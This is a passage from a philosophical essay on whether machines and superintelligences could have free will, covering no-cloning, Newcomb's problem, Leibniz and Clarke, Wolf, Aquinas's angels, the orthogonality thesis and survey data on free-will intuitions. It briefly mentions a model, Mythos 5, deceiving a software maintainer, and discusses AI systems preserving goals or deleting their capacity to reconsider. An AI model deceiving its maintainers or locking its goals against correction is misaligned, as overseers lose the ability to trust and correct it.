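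Physics might also make the machine impossible, because of a result called the no-cloning theorem. Physicists describe the simplest quantum system by two numbers, α and β. In the simplest case, a measurement gives 0 with probability α² and 1 with probability β². Two perfect copies of the system would together be in the state

α²(00) + αβ(01) + αβ(10) + β²(11).

A copying machine has to turn a plain 0 into 00 and a plain 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine must turn a mixture of 0 and 1 into the same mixture of 00 and 11. What comes out is therefore

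α(00) + β(11).

If α² and β² are both one half, measuring two real copies would give 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, but measuring the machine's output would never give 01 or 10. So no machine can copy every quantum state.

Suppose processes in a person's brain amplify microscopic details of this kind, so that her choices sometimes depend on them. A predictor could not copy those details, or measure them without disturbing them. Aaronson distinguishes this unpredictability from the randomness of a radioactive atom's decay, whose probabilities are known. If physicists don't know a quantum state that dates back to the initial conditions of the universe, they may have no agreed way to assign probabilities. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, and Aaronson regards it as necessary for free will. He doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer, and he remains sceptical of the picture.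 He claims only that it is coherent and that scientists could refute it by showing that brains are as predictable as computers with random-number generators.

Even if the picture is correct, it is unclear how it would help Alice. She did not choose the microscopic details, so a decision that depended on them would seem to be luck. Aaronson's unusual reply is to question the Consequence Argument's premise that the past is not up to us. He accepts that nobody can now affect whether a dinosaur kicked a stone. But many different microscopic pasts may fit everything that left a record, and he suggests that our choices may help select one of them. Without this idea, the no-cloning theorem prevents others from copying Alice's microscopic details exactly, but it does not give her any more control over her decisions.

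His case against strong compatibilism is also weaker than it looks. Suppose physicists discover that the predicting machine is possible after all. Alice would still weigh the same considerations and act on them in the same way. We might learn that we understood her completely, but that understanding could include the fact that she acts for reasons.

### Software that anyone can rerun

Engineers can make exact copies of programs on ordinary computers, but not of people. By Aaronson's standard, a superintelligence that ran on ordinary chips would therefore lack a necessary condition for free will. Predicting it would not take a cleverer mind, because a technician who understood nothing about how it worked could run a copy with the same input and random seed and read off the answer.

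In practice, she would need to know the machine's input in advance. This is easy for a machine that answers written questions, but for one that runs a city's water supply she would have to foresee the weather, the burst pipes and everything else its sensors would pick up. She would also face the earlier problem of the defiant agent. If the machine was going to read her forecast, she would have to give the copy the same forecast, and there might be no forecast that would still come true once the machine had read it.

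Being copied can even give a decision more influence. Aaronson illustrates this with Newcomb's problem, in which a highly reliable predictor offers you two closed boxes. The first contains $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. The second always contains $1,000. People who take only the first box end up rich, even though taking both seems bound to leave you $1,000 better off, since the money is already in place. Aaronson would take only the first box. He argues that such a reliable predictor must be running something that amounts to a copy of you, and that you can't rule out being the copy. If you are, your choice affects what goes into the first box through ordinary cause and effect. A program whose engineers always test a copy before deploying it is in much the same situation. When it decides whether to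 obey an instruction, it may be the copy whose behaviour determines what the engineers do next.

Prediction threatens freedom more when the predictor also controls the agent's circumstances. The owner of a program can try a thousand wordings of a request on a copy, find one that produces the answer she wants, and give only that one to the original. Pereboom's neuroscientists do something similar to Plum. A superintelligence with a good enough model of a voter could test speeches on the model before showing her one.

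A forecast that stays in an envelope has no such effect on her. If the speech persuades her by pointing out something true and important, she is still responding to reasons, although someone else chose which ones she would hear. But the search may find a speech that works only because of a quirk in how she reacts to a tone of voice. Then she is like the purchasing program that accepts any offer containing a certain odd string of characters.

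## Whether a mind that always does what is best is free

Even if nobody manipulated a superintelligence, it might lack freedom because it reasoned so well. If it always saw the best option and always took it, it would never have a real alternative. Theologians and philosophers have argued about such a mind for centuries, because many of them thought of God as free as well as perfectly informed, rational and good.

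### The argument about God

In general terms, the difficulty is as follows.

1. A perfectly rational and informed agent sees which of its options is best.
2. It cannot fail to choose the option it sees to be best.
3. So it cannot choose any other option.
4. An agent is free only if it could have chosen another option.
5. So a perfectly rational and informed agent is not free.

The best-known debate on this question is the *Exchange of papers between Leibniz and Clarke* of 1715 and 1716. Gottfried Leibniz, a German philosopher, accepted that God cannot fail to choose the best of all possible worlds, but he denied that this makes the other worlds impossible. He held that a slightly worse world contains no contradiction, unlike a round square, which is absolutely impossible, and that God passes it over only because he is wise. Leibniz called God's need to choose the best a *moral* necessity.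 He thought it leaves God free, and that the most perfect freedom is to have nothing hinder you from acting in the best way.

Leibniz also compared reasons in a mind to weights on a balance. Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher, objected that this makes the mind as passive as the balance. According to Clarke, an agent has the power to act or not to act, and a motive only gives it an occasion to use that power. He argued that God cannot help judging a certain act to be best, but judging is not acting, and God keeps the power to act differently. For example, if God has promised not to destroy the world on a certain day, we can be sure he won't, but he still has the strength to do it.

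The American philosopher William Rowe thought that Leibniz and Clarke both failed to show that a perfect God is free. In his version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Divine Freedom*, he points out that Leibniz regarded it as absolutely necessary both that a perfect God exists and that such a God, if he exists, chooses the best world. Whatever follows from absolutely necessary truths is also absolutely necessary, so on Leibniz's own principles God could not have chosen differently. Against Clarke, Rowe argues that having the strength to break a promise is not the same as being able to *choose* to break it. If God is good by nature, there is no possible situation in which he makes that choice, so it is not in his power.

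As O'Connor sums up the result in his review of Rowe's 2004 book *Can God Be Free?*, believers must either say that there is a best possible world and that God did not choose it freely, or give up the idea of a perfect creator. O'Connor suggests a way out. He says that to choose freely is to be the ultimate origin of one's choice. A created being needs significantly different alternatives to be that origin, but God does not, because he owes his existence to nothing.

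O'Connor's solution would not work for a superintelligence, because people would have created it. Rowe's proof would not apply to it, because its engineers might have built it badly, so its perfect rationality would not be absolutely necessary. But that adds very little to its freedom, since it could have chosen differently only if someone had built it differently or a fault had damaged it.

Wes Morriston offers a closer comparison, described in the 2025 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom*, by Klaas Kraay. Morriston imagines Bonnie Chance, a finite person who comes into existence by chance, without a cause, and whose nature prevents her from ever choosing against reason or morality. He thinks she is clearly not free, because her nature, rather than she herself, is responsible for her good behaviour. Thomas Talbott replies, in God's case, that an essence is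 an abstract object and cannot cause anything. This reply would not work for a machine, because its program and weights do cause things.

Leibniz had a better reply when he told Clarke that motives are the mind's own dispositions to act, not something outside it like weights on a balance. If Bonnie's nature consists of her dispositions to act, it is not a separate thing that forces her to be good. An incompatibilist can accept this and still say that Bonnie had no alternative, so the reply answers only the complaint that something other than Bonnie was in charge.

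### Being unable to do wrong

Kant argues in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* that the same moral laws would apply to a perfectly good will, which he calls a holy will, but not as commands. Telling a woman that she ought to keep her promise makes sense because she might break it. A holy will would keep the promise anyway, so Kant thinks that "ought" is out of place.

Neither a holy will nor a stone needs commands, but a holy will, unlike a stone, acts on its understanding of what is good. So although it would make no sense to command a perfectly good machine, that would not show that the machine was unfree.

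The American philosopher Susan Wolf defends a stronger claim in *Asymmetrical freedom* (1980). She argues that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is free and responsible even if determinism is true, but someone who does the wrong thing is free and responsible only if he could have done otherwise. Suppose a shopkeeper gives two customers too much change. One returns the extra money because she sees that it isn't hers, and the other keeps it. Given their characters, neither could have done otherwise. Wolf would give the first customer credit but would not blame the second.

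Her reason, according to *Freedom and Reason*, is that it is hard to see why anyone would want to be able to act for reasons other than goodness and truth. In a later book, *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), she says that we want to be free of whatever prevents us from appreciating the world properly and choosing how to live in that light, not independent of the world.

On Wolf's account, a machine with a deterministic program is free whenever it does the right thing for the right reasons, and unfree whenever it does wrong. So Wolf would reject the idea that Mythos 5 came closer to being free when it deceived a software maintainer. On her view, developers who trained a model to recognise and act on good reasons would make it freer, even if it could then do nothing else.

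Galen Strawson would object that the honest customer was just as lucky in her character as the other customer was unlucky. Wolf's defenders can answer that the same test applies to both: whether the person is able to do the right thing for the right reasons. The honest customer passes because she does it. This answer seems right about what makes an ability valuable, but it does not show that she has ultimate desert, which is what Strawson was asking about.

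The fact that the shopkeeper should thank her does not prove that she is free, either. The philosopher Thomas Senor imagines an aunt whose upbringing and religious convictions leave her unable to resist sending you generous presents. He thinks you should thank her even if she does not send them freely, because she means to benefit you.

### Luther's stand

When the authorities asked Martin Luther to withdraw his criticisms of the Roman Catholic Church, he allegedly answered, "Here I stand; I can do no other." List reports that Dennett used this case in 1984 to argue that freedom does not require alternatives. Dennett accepted that Luther could not have done otherwise, but still regarded the choice as free because Luther was its author. List thinks Luther could have recanted, though only by abandoning his values. Luther was not prepared to do that, but in List's view he still had a genuine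 choice and strongly rejected one option.

Both readings are plausible for a human being, but they give different results for a perfectly rational mind. List asks whether an agent in the same state of mind might do something else. A man with all of Luther's convictions might still lose his nerve, so recanting was possible for Luther. If a mind is made so that it always takes the option it judges best, it has no possible history in which it judges one option best and takes another. Only the rational option would then be possible, and List's distinction between what is possible for an agent and what is rational for it would disappear. List would have to call such a mind unfree, while Dennett could call it free.

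Suppose an engineer added a fault to the machine that runs a city's water supply, so that about once in a million decisions it took an option it judged to be worse. On List's definition, the machine would then have alternatives it had lacked before, and so it might become free. But it is hard to believe that such a fault could give a machine anything worth calling freedom. List could require that the machine control these lapses, but then he would have to explain how it could control a choice that went against everything it wanted.

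### Angels

The angels described by medieval theologians are more like a superintelligence than God is, because they were created and can go wrong. *Aquinas on the fixity of the will after death* explains that for Thomas Aquinas, who wrote in the thirteenth century, angels grasp in a single act how premises and conclusions are related, without reasoning from one thought to the next.

Aquinas thought that angels choose freely but irrevocably, because they see the whole matter at once. A person can change her mind after choosing, perhaps because she notices something she had overlooked or because her anger fades. An angel can go either way before it chooses, but afterwards it has no such reason to reconsider. In *Summa Theologica*, he says that angels who cannot sin have greater liberty than people, who can.

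According to *The Angelic Will*, John Duns Scotus disagreed. He thought the will can go wrong even when the intellect has made no mistake, because a free choice need not follow the intellect's judgement. Clarke later said much the same about God. Scotus held that the fallen angels could have repented after each of many sins, and that God's decree finally fixed them in evil. *Necessary (and Free?) Obstinacy* (Hoffmann 2020) describes how theologians from Aquinas onwards looked for a psychological cause as well as this external one.

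The same question would arise about a machine that adopted a goal and never gave it up. If its engineers had write-protected the goal, the cause of its constancy would be external, as in Scotus. If the machine could still change the goal but had considered everything relevant and never found a reason to, its constancy would not be evidence that it was unfree.

But a machine cannot be in the position of Aquinas's angels, because it reasons in steps and keeps receiving new facts through its sensors. A burst pipe next week may show that it was wrong about the reservoirs. It could still make a choice irrevocable, for example by deleting the code that would let it reconsider. It would then keep to the choice because it could no longer respond to reasons, not because it had already responded to all of them, as Aquinas's angel has.

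### Best by whose standard

Leibniz and Aquinas assumed that a perfect mind aims at what is really good. Bostrom argues instead that nearly any final goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence, which he calls the *orthogonality thesis*. If he is right, a superintelligence would choose what was best by the standard of its own goal. For the water machine, that might be keeping the pressure as steady as possible, whatever happened to the hospital.

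Leibniz's account of freedom then looks less attractive. Adams (2004), in *Moral Necessity*, quotes a private remark in which Leibniz says it is better to recognise no moral necessity except to do good. But Leibniz told Clarke that it is also a moral necessity for every mind to follow its strongest inclination. On this wider version, a machine that pursued steady pressure unhindered would imitate God's freedom only from a distance, since it would follow its strongest inclination without aiming at the good. On Wolf's view, it would be free when it cut off the hospital only if it could recognise and act on the reasons against doing so.

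In *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press), the philosopher Tim Mulgan contrasts two views of whether rationality leads to goodness. Followers of David Hume think that learning about the world can tell you how to satisfy your desires but cannot show that your basic desires are mistaken. Kantians think that some things are worth wanting, and that rational beings who learned enough would come to want them.

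Mulgan describes one way this might happen. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with any goal. Superintelligences trying to understand the universe fully might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and that discovery might lead them to freely abandon their earlier desires. He warns that the values they came to share might not include concern for humans. A machine designed to be friendly might find out that humans do not matter and reluctantly disregard them.

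In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung takes Bostrom's side. He begins with the best evidence against his view, which is that intelligence seems to help people think about morality. Aaronson has pointed out, for example, that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that since even humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable, a superintelligence should be able to as well.

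Dung accepts that a machine might be able to change its final goal, and that it might know perfectly well which goals are moral. But he argues that a machine with some other final goal would usually have no reason to adopt moral ones, because giving up its present goal would make that goal harder to achieve. Bostrom argues similarly that machines would tend to keep their goals unchanged.

This shows that the machine would lack a reason of the kind its goal provides, but a Kantian thinks there are also reasons that do not depend on what anyone wants. Dung separately rejects an objection that assumes both that there are objective moral facts and that moral judgements necessarily motivate whoever makes them. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a mind could fully understand that an act was wrong and be completely unmoved. Some people seem to be like this, which favours Dung, though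 a Kantian will say that they are not fully rational. Dung also gives tentative reasons to expect the thesis to hold for systems trained by methods like today's, especially reinforcement learning.

If Dung is right, greater intelligence will not make a machine free in Wolf's sense, and its developers will have to give it the right goals. If the Kantians are right, and the values that rational minds converge on are correct, a superintelligence could end up with something like Kant's holy will, whatever its developers wanted.

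### When no option is best

A mind that must take the best option still has to choose when no single option is best. Suppose the water machine can draw on either of two reservoirs, and each would restore 97 per cent of normal pressure. Leibniz thought a perfectly wise mind would never face such a choice. He held that there is a sufficient reason for everything, so God would never create two things exactly alike and then have to treat them differently. Clarke replied that an agent can have a good reason to take one of two equal options without a reason to prefer either.

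Clarke's view fits machines better. A programmer can tell the machine to use whichever reservoir comes first on its list. Leibniz might call the order of the list a sufficient reason, since he thought some unconscious perception explains which foot a man puts over a threshold first. But being first on the list doesn't count in favour of a reservoir.

Philosophers call choosing between equally good options *picking*, and it involves little freedom. Edward Wierenga objects that if God were free only in such cases, he would be free only when it did not matter what he did.

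Some options cannot be compared, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher William Mann, a woman named Teresa has to choose between serving the dying poor in Calcutta and pursuing a successful career in opera. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better choice. But one more outstanding performance of *Tosca* would surely not settle the matter in favour of opera, so the two careers are not equal.

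Some philosophers think God could choose freely between worlds related in this way. His choice might express his character, or certain features of one world might impress him. Critics say these are not reasons. Brian Leftow answers that even if God has no reason for his preferences, it is more rational to act on them than to ignore them and choose at random. A choice like Teresa's can therefore belong to the agent in a way that picking a reservoir does not.

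But a superintelligence might have fewer such choices than people do. An agent whose preferences are complete never finds two outcomes incomparable. The water machine would judge Teresa's two careers by their effect on water pressure and presumably be indifferent between them. Only a mind with several ultimate goals and no fixed rate for trading one against another would find her choice hard in the way she does.

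### When there is no time to find the best

Rowe also considered the possibility that God has no best option because for every world there is a better one. He argued that God could not then be perfect, because whatever minimum value a creator required of a world, another creator could require more and would be a better being for having the higher standard. Bruce Langtry replies that an agent who faces an endless series of better options should settle for one that is good enough.

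Every physical mind has a similar problem, because its time is limited. A water system with 300 valves, each either open or shut, has 2 to the power 300 possible settings, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. No physical computer could check them one by one, though a clever method might not need to. Suppose a pump fails, and the system loses 4 percentage points of pressure for every second the machine spends searching for a plan.

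| Seconds of search | Pressure the best plan so far would restore | Cost of the delay | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| 2 | 90 | 8 | 82 |
| 3 | 95 | 12 | 83 |
| 4 | 97.5 | 16 | 81.5 |

The machine should stop after three seconds, but it can't know this at the start because it doesn't yet know what it will find. It could estimate how the search will go, but the estimate also takes time, and it would have to decide how much time to spend on that. At some point it has to act without proof that this was the best time to stop. Rowe's complaint about low standards does not apply here, because looking for a better plan takes the machine more time, whereas a God who insisted on a better world would lose nothing by it.

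A physical mind therefore does not always see which option is best, so the argument at the beginning of this section fails at its first step. But we can repair the argument by replacing "best" with "what seems best when the search ends". If the machine must choose what seems best at that point, it still has no alternative.

The repaired argument no longer depends on superior intelligence. On this argument, a machine has no alternative because it always acts on its judgement, however poor that judgement is. A simple chess program does this too, since it always plays the move it scores highest. If the argument works, it applies to all such machines, and a superintelligence is no less free than the chess program.

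### Whether deliberation needs uncertainty

It seems odd to deliberate if you already know what you will do. Richard Swinburne thinks that foreknowledge would take away God's freedom, and that God therefore chooses not to know some of his own future actions. Michael Martin objects that such a God could not tell whether he was going to intervene in nature, and so could not foresee the long-term consequences of his actions or know whether they were right overall.

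Evan Fales sees no need for this sacrifice. He thinks God can see what reason requires without working it out, and still act for that reason. People sometimes do the same. A woman who pulls a child out of the path of a car acts freely, even though she does not deliberate first. If Fales is right, deliberation is only how limited minds find out what they have reason to do, and a mind that did not need it would be no less free.

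A physical mind would need to deliberate anyway, because its sensors and memory are limited and it generally has no quicker way to learn what it will decide than to decide. It could know some of its decisions in advance, but so can we. I know that I won't drink the bleach under the sink, and knowing this doesn't make me any less free when I leave it there.

The water machine would therefore be uncertain about next week's rain and about which plan was best, however fast its computer was, but it would never be uncertain about whether steady pressure was worth pursuing. Human beings also deliberate about what is worth pursuing. Even if Teresa knew everything about both careers and had years to think, she would still have to decide which mattered more to her. A superintelligence with a single fixed goal would have no such decision to make, however much it knew and however long it had to think.

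## Whether human disagreement shows that the question is beyond us

Philosophers disagree about almost every argument for or against free will in machines, and most of these disagreements began as disagreements about people. Two thousand years of work have not settled whether people are free, so perhaps human minds cannot settle it. In that case, we could hardly hope to say whether a far more capable mind is free.

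### How far philosophers disagree

The best figures come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran online. They invited 7,685 academic philosophers, of whom 1,785 completed the survey and 1,758 answered the question on free will.

| Answer | Per cent |
| --- | --- |
| Accept or lean towards compatibilism | 59.2 |
| Accept or lean towards libertarianism | 18.8 |
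| Accept or lean towards "no free will" | 11.2 |
| Undecided | 4.6 |
| An alternative view | 2.6 |
| The question is too unclear to answer | 2.5 |
| There is no fact of the matter | 1.0 |
| Other | 0.7 |

(A few respondents accepted more than one view, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100.)

These philosophers disagreed, but fewer than 5 per cent were undecided, and only about 3.5 per cent thought the question was too unclear or had no true answer. The balance of views has also changed little since a 2009 survey. In comparable departments, support for compatibilism rose from 59.1 to 62.8 per cent, while libertarianism fell from 13.8 to 12.8 per cent and "no free will" from 12.2 to 10.0 per cent.

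Philosophers agree more about free will than about several other central questions. Only 37 per cent of survey respondents supported the most popular theory in ethics, and 44 per cent supported the most popular account of what makes someone the same person over time. But fewer than a quarter of those invited took part, and about 80 per cent of those who did placed themselves in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking universities. We can infer little from these figures about philosophers elsewhere.

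Bourget and Chalmers did not ask about free will in machines, but they did ask which groups have at least some conscious members. For future AI systems, 39 per cent of respondents said yes, 27 per cent said no, and about a third said neither. These responses look much more like bafflement than the answers about free will do.

### What people outside philosophy think

Philosophers may disagree about free will only because of their philosophical training. Psychologists and philosophers have tested this by describing deterministic worlds to people with no training in philosophy.

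In *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?* (2006), Eddy Nahmias, Stephen Morris and colleagues asked students to imagine a supercomputer that can deduce the future from the laws of nature and the present state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a particular bank on a particular day, and he does. Most of the students said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will (76 per cent) and that he was to blame (83 per cent). Most people therefore seemed to be compatibilists.

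In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) got the opposite result by asking a more general question. They described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything, including every decision. When they asked whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible, 86 per cent of participants said no. But when they told other participants about Bill, who lives in the same universe and kills his wife and three children to be with his secretary, 72 per cent said he was fully morally responsible.

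Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger at Bill was distorting the answers. In a further experiment, 64 per cent of participants held a rapist in the deterministic universe responsible, but only 23 per cent held a tax cheat responsible. Nahmias instead thinks the general question misleads people, because many hear "it had to happen" as meaning that it would have happened whatever the person thought or wanted, which does not follow from determinism. Both explanations may be partly right, since the tax cheat's case is also concrete and most participants still did not hold him responsible.

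*For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey on this question of 5,268 people in twenty countries and sixteen languages. Some read about Bill, whose decision to kill is the inevitable result of earlier events. Others read about Martin, who has a chip in his brain that lets scientists change his decisions. Martin is wondering whether to kill his friend Adam, and the scientists have agreed to make him do it if he decides against it. He decides to kill Adam, so they never interfere. Like Bill, Martin could not have avoided the killing, but earlier events did not make his decision inevitable.

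| | Martin | Bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants who said he acted freely | 82 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Control (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Blame (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Punishment (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 5.0 |

These figures leave out people who misunderstood the story. Of those who read about Bill, 31 per cent were left out because they insisted that the past had not brought about his decision. More than half of the remaining participants denied that Bill acted freely, yet on average they still wanted him punished.

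Answers also varied by region. Participants in Europe, the Middle East and the Americas thought Martin freer and more blameworthy than Bill, while those in most of the Asian countries blamed the two about equally. Hannikainen and colleagues suggest that people in South and East Asia pay more attention to a person's circumstances when explaining his actions, and so care less whether he is their ultimate source.

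Participants also answered three puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Those who did better were less inclined to say that Bill was free, but the correlation was only −0.16, which accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the answers about him. This is weak evidence that careful thought favours incompatibilism, and most professional philosophers, who have thought about the question far longer than anyone in the study, are compatibilists.

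### Judgements about robots

People are less willing to attribute free will to machines than to humans who behave the same way. In *When Do Robots have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall asked students to imagine robots that only an X-ray could distinguish from humans. One robot yells when a car door slams on its hand. Another stands in a shop with two boxes of cereal, then puts one back. The students gave these robots much lower scores for free will than other students gave to humans who did the same things. However, the robots' scores were near the middle of the scale, so many students may have been unsure whether the robots had free will.

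Half of the students who read about robots were told that the robots had acquired their abilities from experience, and half that programmers had put everything in beforehand. Maier thought that a trained system escapes the objection that people programmed it, but the distinction made no detectable difference to these students' judgments.

In a second experiment, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall told some students that the robots really felt pain and emotions, and others that they only appeared to. The first group attributed more free will to the robots, but only by about 0.3 of a point on a seven-point scale, which was barely statistically significant, and did not consider them any more responsible. Joshua Shepherd had earlier found a clearer effect with a robot called Sal, who finds a wallet and either steals or returns it. Participants tended to call Sal free and responsible when Shepherd described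 him as conscious, and tended not to when he was described as not conscious. Ordinary opinion therefore gives some support to the link the Sharif researchers draw between feeling and free will, though the strength of that support varies between experiments.

Disagreement about machines is part of a wider disagreement about what has a mind. Astobiza (2023) points out in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?* that some people see minds in companies, while others are reluctant to attribute them to animals or even other people.

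These surveys are useful evidence about why people disagree, though they can't establish whether a robot would be free. The same population gives opposite answers to a general question and a particular one, and many people say a man isn't free but still want to punish him. The conflict seems to exist within each of us as well as between philosophical schools.

### The argument from disagreement

Someone who thinks the question is beyond us might argue as follows.

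1. Able people have worked on the problem of free will for two thousand years without agreeing.
2. The best explanation is a limit in human faculties.
3. So the answer is closed to us.
4. So we cannot say whether a superintelligence is free.

Philosophers still disagree about free will, but they have settled several smaller points. Hardly any of them now think that determinism means the same as predictability, or that chance alone would give anyone control. A question can also stay open for two thousand years and then be answered. The ancient Greeks argued about whether matter was made of atoms, and scientists were still arguing about it around 1900, when new experiments settled the question within about a decade. In 1890, someone could have used the length of that dispute to argue that the structure of matter was beyond human understanding.

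Disagreement also has many other possible explanations. The philosopher Bertrand Russell noted that once people can answer a question definitely, they stop counting it as philosophy and give it to a science, so the questions that remain will always look unanswerable. Some of the dispute about free will is verbal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that even "moral responsibility", the term philosophers often use to explain what they mean by free will, has several incompatible uses. Some of the dispute depends on other beliefs, since philosophers who believe in God are more likely to be libertarians about free will. Some of it is ordinary ignorance, because nobody yet knows whether undetermined events in the brain affect what people decide.

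Disagreement tells us little about the limits of our faculties, as Newcomb's problem shows. The choice is between taking only a closed box and taking it along with a second box, after a reliable predictor of the choice has decided what to put in the closed one. The problem can be stated in a few lines, and the arithmetic is trivial. In the PhilPapers survey, 39 per cent of respondents would take both boxes and 31 per cent would take one. They understand the problem but differ about what counts as a good reason to act, so it would be strange to attribute their disagreement to something human beings can't grasp.

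The same may be true of desert. Neither Pereboom nor his opponents need be missing a concept that a cleverer mind would have.

Somebody can also be right even though others disagree. If compatibilism is true, 59 per cent of the philosophers in the survey are already right about whether free will can exist in a deterministic world. If the sceptics are right, 11 per cent already have the answer. In either case, the question is not beyond us in the sense that no human could think of the answer.

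However, someone can believe the truth without knowing it. Van Inwagen raised this difficulty about himself and David Lewis in 1996. Lewis was at least as able a philosopher and understood every argument van Inwagen could offer, but he rejected van Inwagen's view that determinism rules out free will. Van Inwagen's best guess was that he had some insight that Lewis lacked and that he could not put into words. Lewis could have said the same about him. Some philosophers think that both should have become much less confident. Others think that two people with the same evidence can reasonably reach different conclusions, and 70 per cent of those who answered that question in the PhilPapers survey agreed. On either view, disagreement may be a reason for doubt, but it does not show that nobody could ever find better evidence.

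### McGinn and Chomsky on the limits of the mind

The best argument that the question is beyond us starts from the fact that human beings are animals, not from human disagreement. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished in the 1970s between *problems*, which we have some idea how to approach, and *mysteries*, which are as obscure to us now as when people first raised them. A rat can learn its way through many mazes but not through one where it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, because it cannot form the idea of a prime number. Chomsky thought it would be surprising if human beings were the only animals without such limits. He added that our limits have the same source as our abilities. The genes that make an embryo grow arms prevent it from growing wings, and a mind built to find certain theories easily will be bad at finding others. He suspected that how people choose what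 to do is a mystery for us.

This makes it likely that some questions are beyond us, but it does not show which ones. The philosopher Colin McGinn tried to identify them in *Problems in Philosophy* (1993). He had earlier defined *cognitive closure*, roughly, by saying that a mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand the theory. A dog is closed to quantum physics in this sense, but quantum physics is still natural. McGinn thinks that free will is natural too, and that a correct theory explains it, but that human beings cannot grasp this theory.

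McGinn's reason is that we understand things mainly by taking them apart, finding the laws by which their parts combine, and working out how the whole behaves. This method works for molecules, bodies and the grammar of sentences. He argues that it fails for free choices, because a choice does not seem to be made up of smaller events combined according to laws, and when we describe it that way, the freedom seems to disappear.

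He also thinks this failure is recognisable, because philosophers faced with a question they cannot answer move between four positions. Some reduce the puzzling thing to something familiar, as compatibilists do when they say that a free act is one caused by the agent's own desires. Some say that it is real but that nothing more basic explains it. Others attribute it to something miraculous, such as a soul outside nature. The rest deny that it exists. Each position attracts people because of the faults of the others, but nobody finds any of them satisfactory for long.

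This describes the free will debate well, but debates about life once followed much the same pattern. Some people said that a living body was only a machine, others that it contained an inexplicable vital force, and others that God had breathed a soul into it. Biologists eventually explained growth, inheritance and metabolism by the method McGinn describes. He can reply that the method turned out to suit life but does not suit free will. But nobody could have known in 1800 that it would suit life, and they could not have learned it from the pattern of the debate.

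It is also doubtful that the method fails with choice. We can take a planning program apart and see how it generates options, compares them and acts on the result. McGinn would say that this explains only a process of selection and leaves out the freedom, but a compatibilist would say that it leaves nothing out. McGinn's claim that the true theory is beyond us therefore depends on rejecting compatibilism, which most philosophers in the survey accept.

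### A mystery without closure

In *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), van Inwagen says there is a strong argument that free will cannot exist if determinism is true and another that it cannot exist if determinism is false. He also thinks people undeniably have free will, so he concludes that one of the arguments must contain a mistake, but he does not know where it is.

To show the difficulty with chance, van Inwagen imagines that Alice is deciding whether to lie, and that her choice is undetermined. After she tells the truth, God returns the universe to exactly the state it was in a minute earlier and lets events run again. He does this a thousand times. Sometimes Alice lies and sometimes she tells the truth, and over the replays the proportion of lies settles towards some figure, perhaps 30 per cent. Anyone who had watched the first several hundred replays would think that the next result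 was a matter of chance. Van Inwagen argues that it would not help to say that Alice herself, rather than any event in her, causes the choice, because the replays would look the same.

The essay also contains a good example of progress. Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument uses the rule that N*q* follows from N*p* and N(if *p*, then *q*), where N*p* means "*p* is true, and nobody has or ever had any choice about whether *p* is true". The rule looks obvious. If nobody has a choice about whether the sun will explode, or about whether everyone will die if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether everyone will die.

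In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that the rule fails. Suppose Alice could toss a coin but doesn't, and nobody can control how a tossed coin lands.

- Let *p* be "the coin does not land heads". This is true, and nobody had a choice about it, since nobody could have made the coin land heads. So N*p*.
- Let *q* be "the coin does not land tails". For the same reason, N*q*.
- Van Inwagen's rule, together with the principle that nobody has a choice about logical truths, allows us to combine these. It is a logical truth that if *p*, then if *q*, then both. So nobody has a choice about that conditional. Applying the rule once with N*p* and once with N*q* gives N(*p* and *q*).
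- But Alice did have a choice about whether "*p* and *q*" was true. If she had tossed the coin, it would have landed one way or the other.

Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample. He repaired the argument by reading "no choice" more strictly, so that N*p* requires that nobody could have done anything after which *p* might have been false. Alice could have tossed the coin, and it might then have landed heads, so N*p* is false on this reading and the counterexample fails. Compatibilists still reject the conclusion, but everyone involved learned something about the argument. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that human reason can make no progress on the subject.

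### Replies to the claim of closure

Daniel Dennett answers McGinn and Chomsky in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) by pointing out a difference between us and the animals in their examples. A monkey can understand neither a question about electrons nor its answer, so electrons do not puzzle it. Humans have language, which lets them form and understand an unlimited number of new questions. Dennett sees no reason to think that we could understand a question but not its answer.

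This reply is too quick, because a short question might have an answer that is too long or too difficult for any human being. A clever child can understand the question Pierre de Fermat raised in 1637, whether any positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s that none do, and very few adults can follow his proof.

Uriah Kriegel makes a more careful point in *The New Mysterianism and the Thesis of Cognitive Closure* (2003). He accepts that we may understand a problem without knowing its solution, but he thinks it makes no sense to say we understand a problem if we could not even understand what would count as solving it. The child knows that three such numbers, or a proof that there are none, would answer Fermat's question. Kriegel's argument suggests that if we have no idea what would count as explaining free will, we have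 not yet understood the problem. Clarifying the question may then be more useful than waiting for a more capable mind to answer it.

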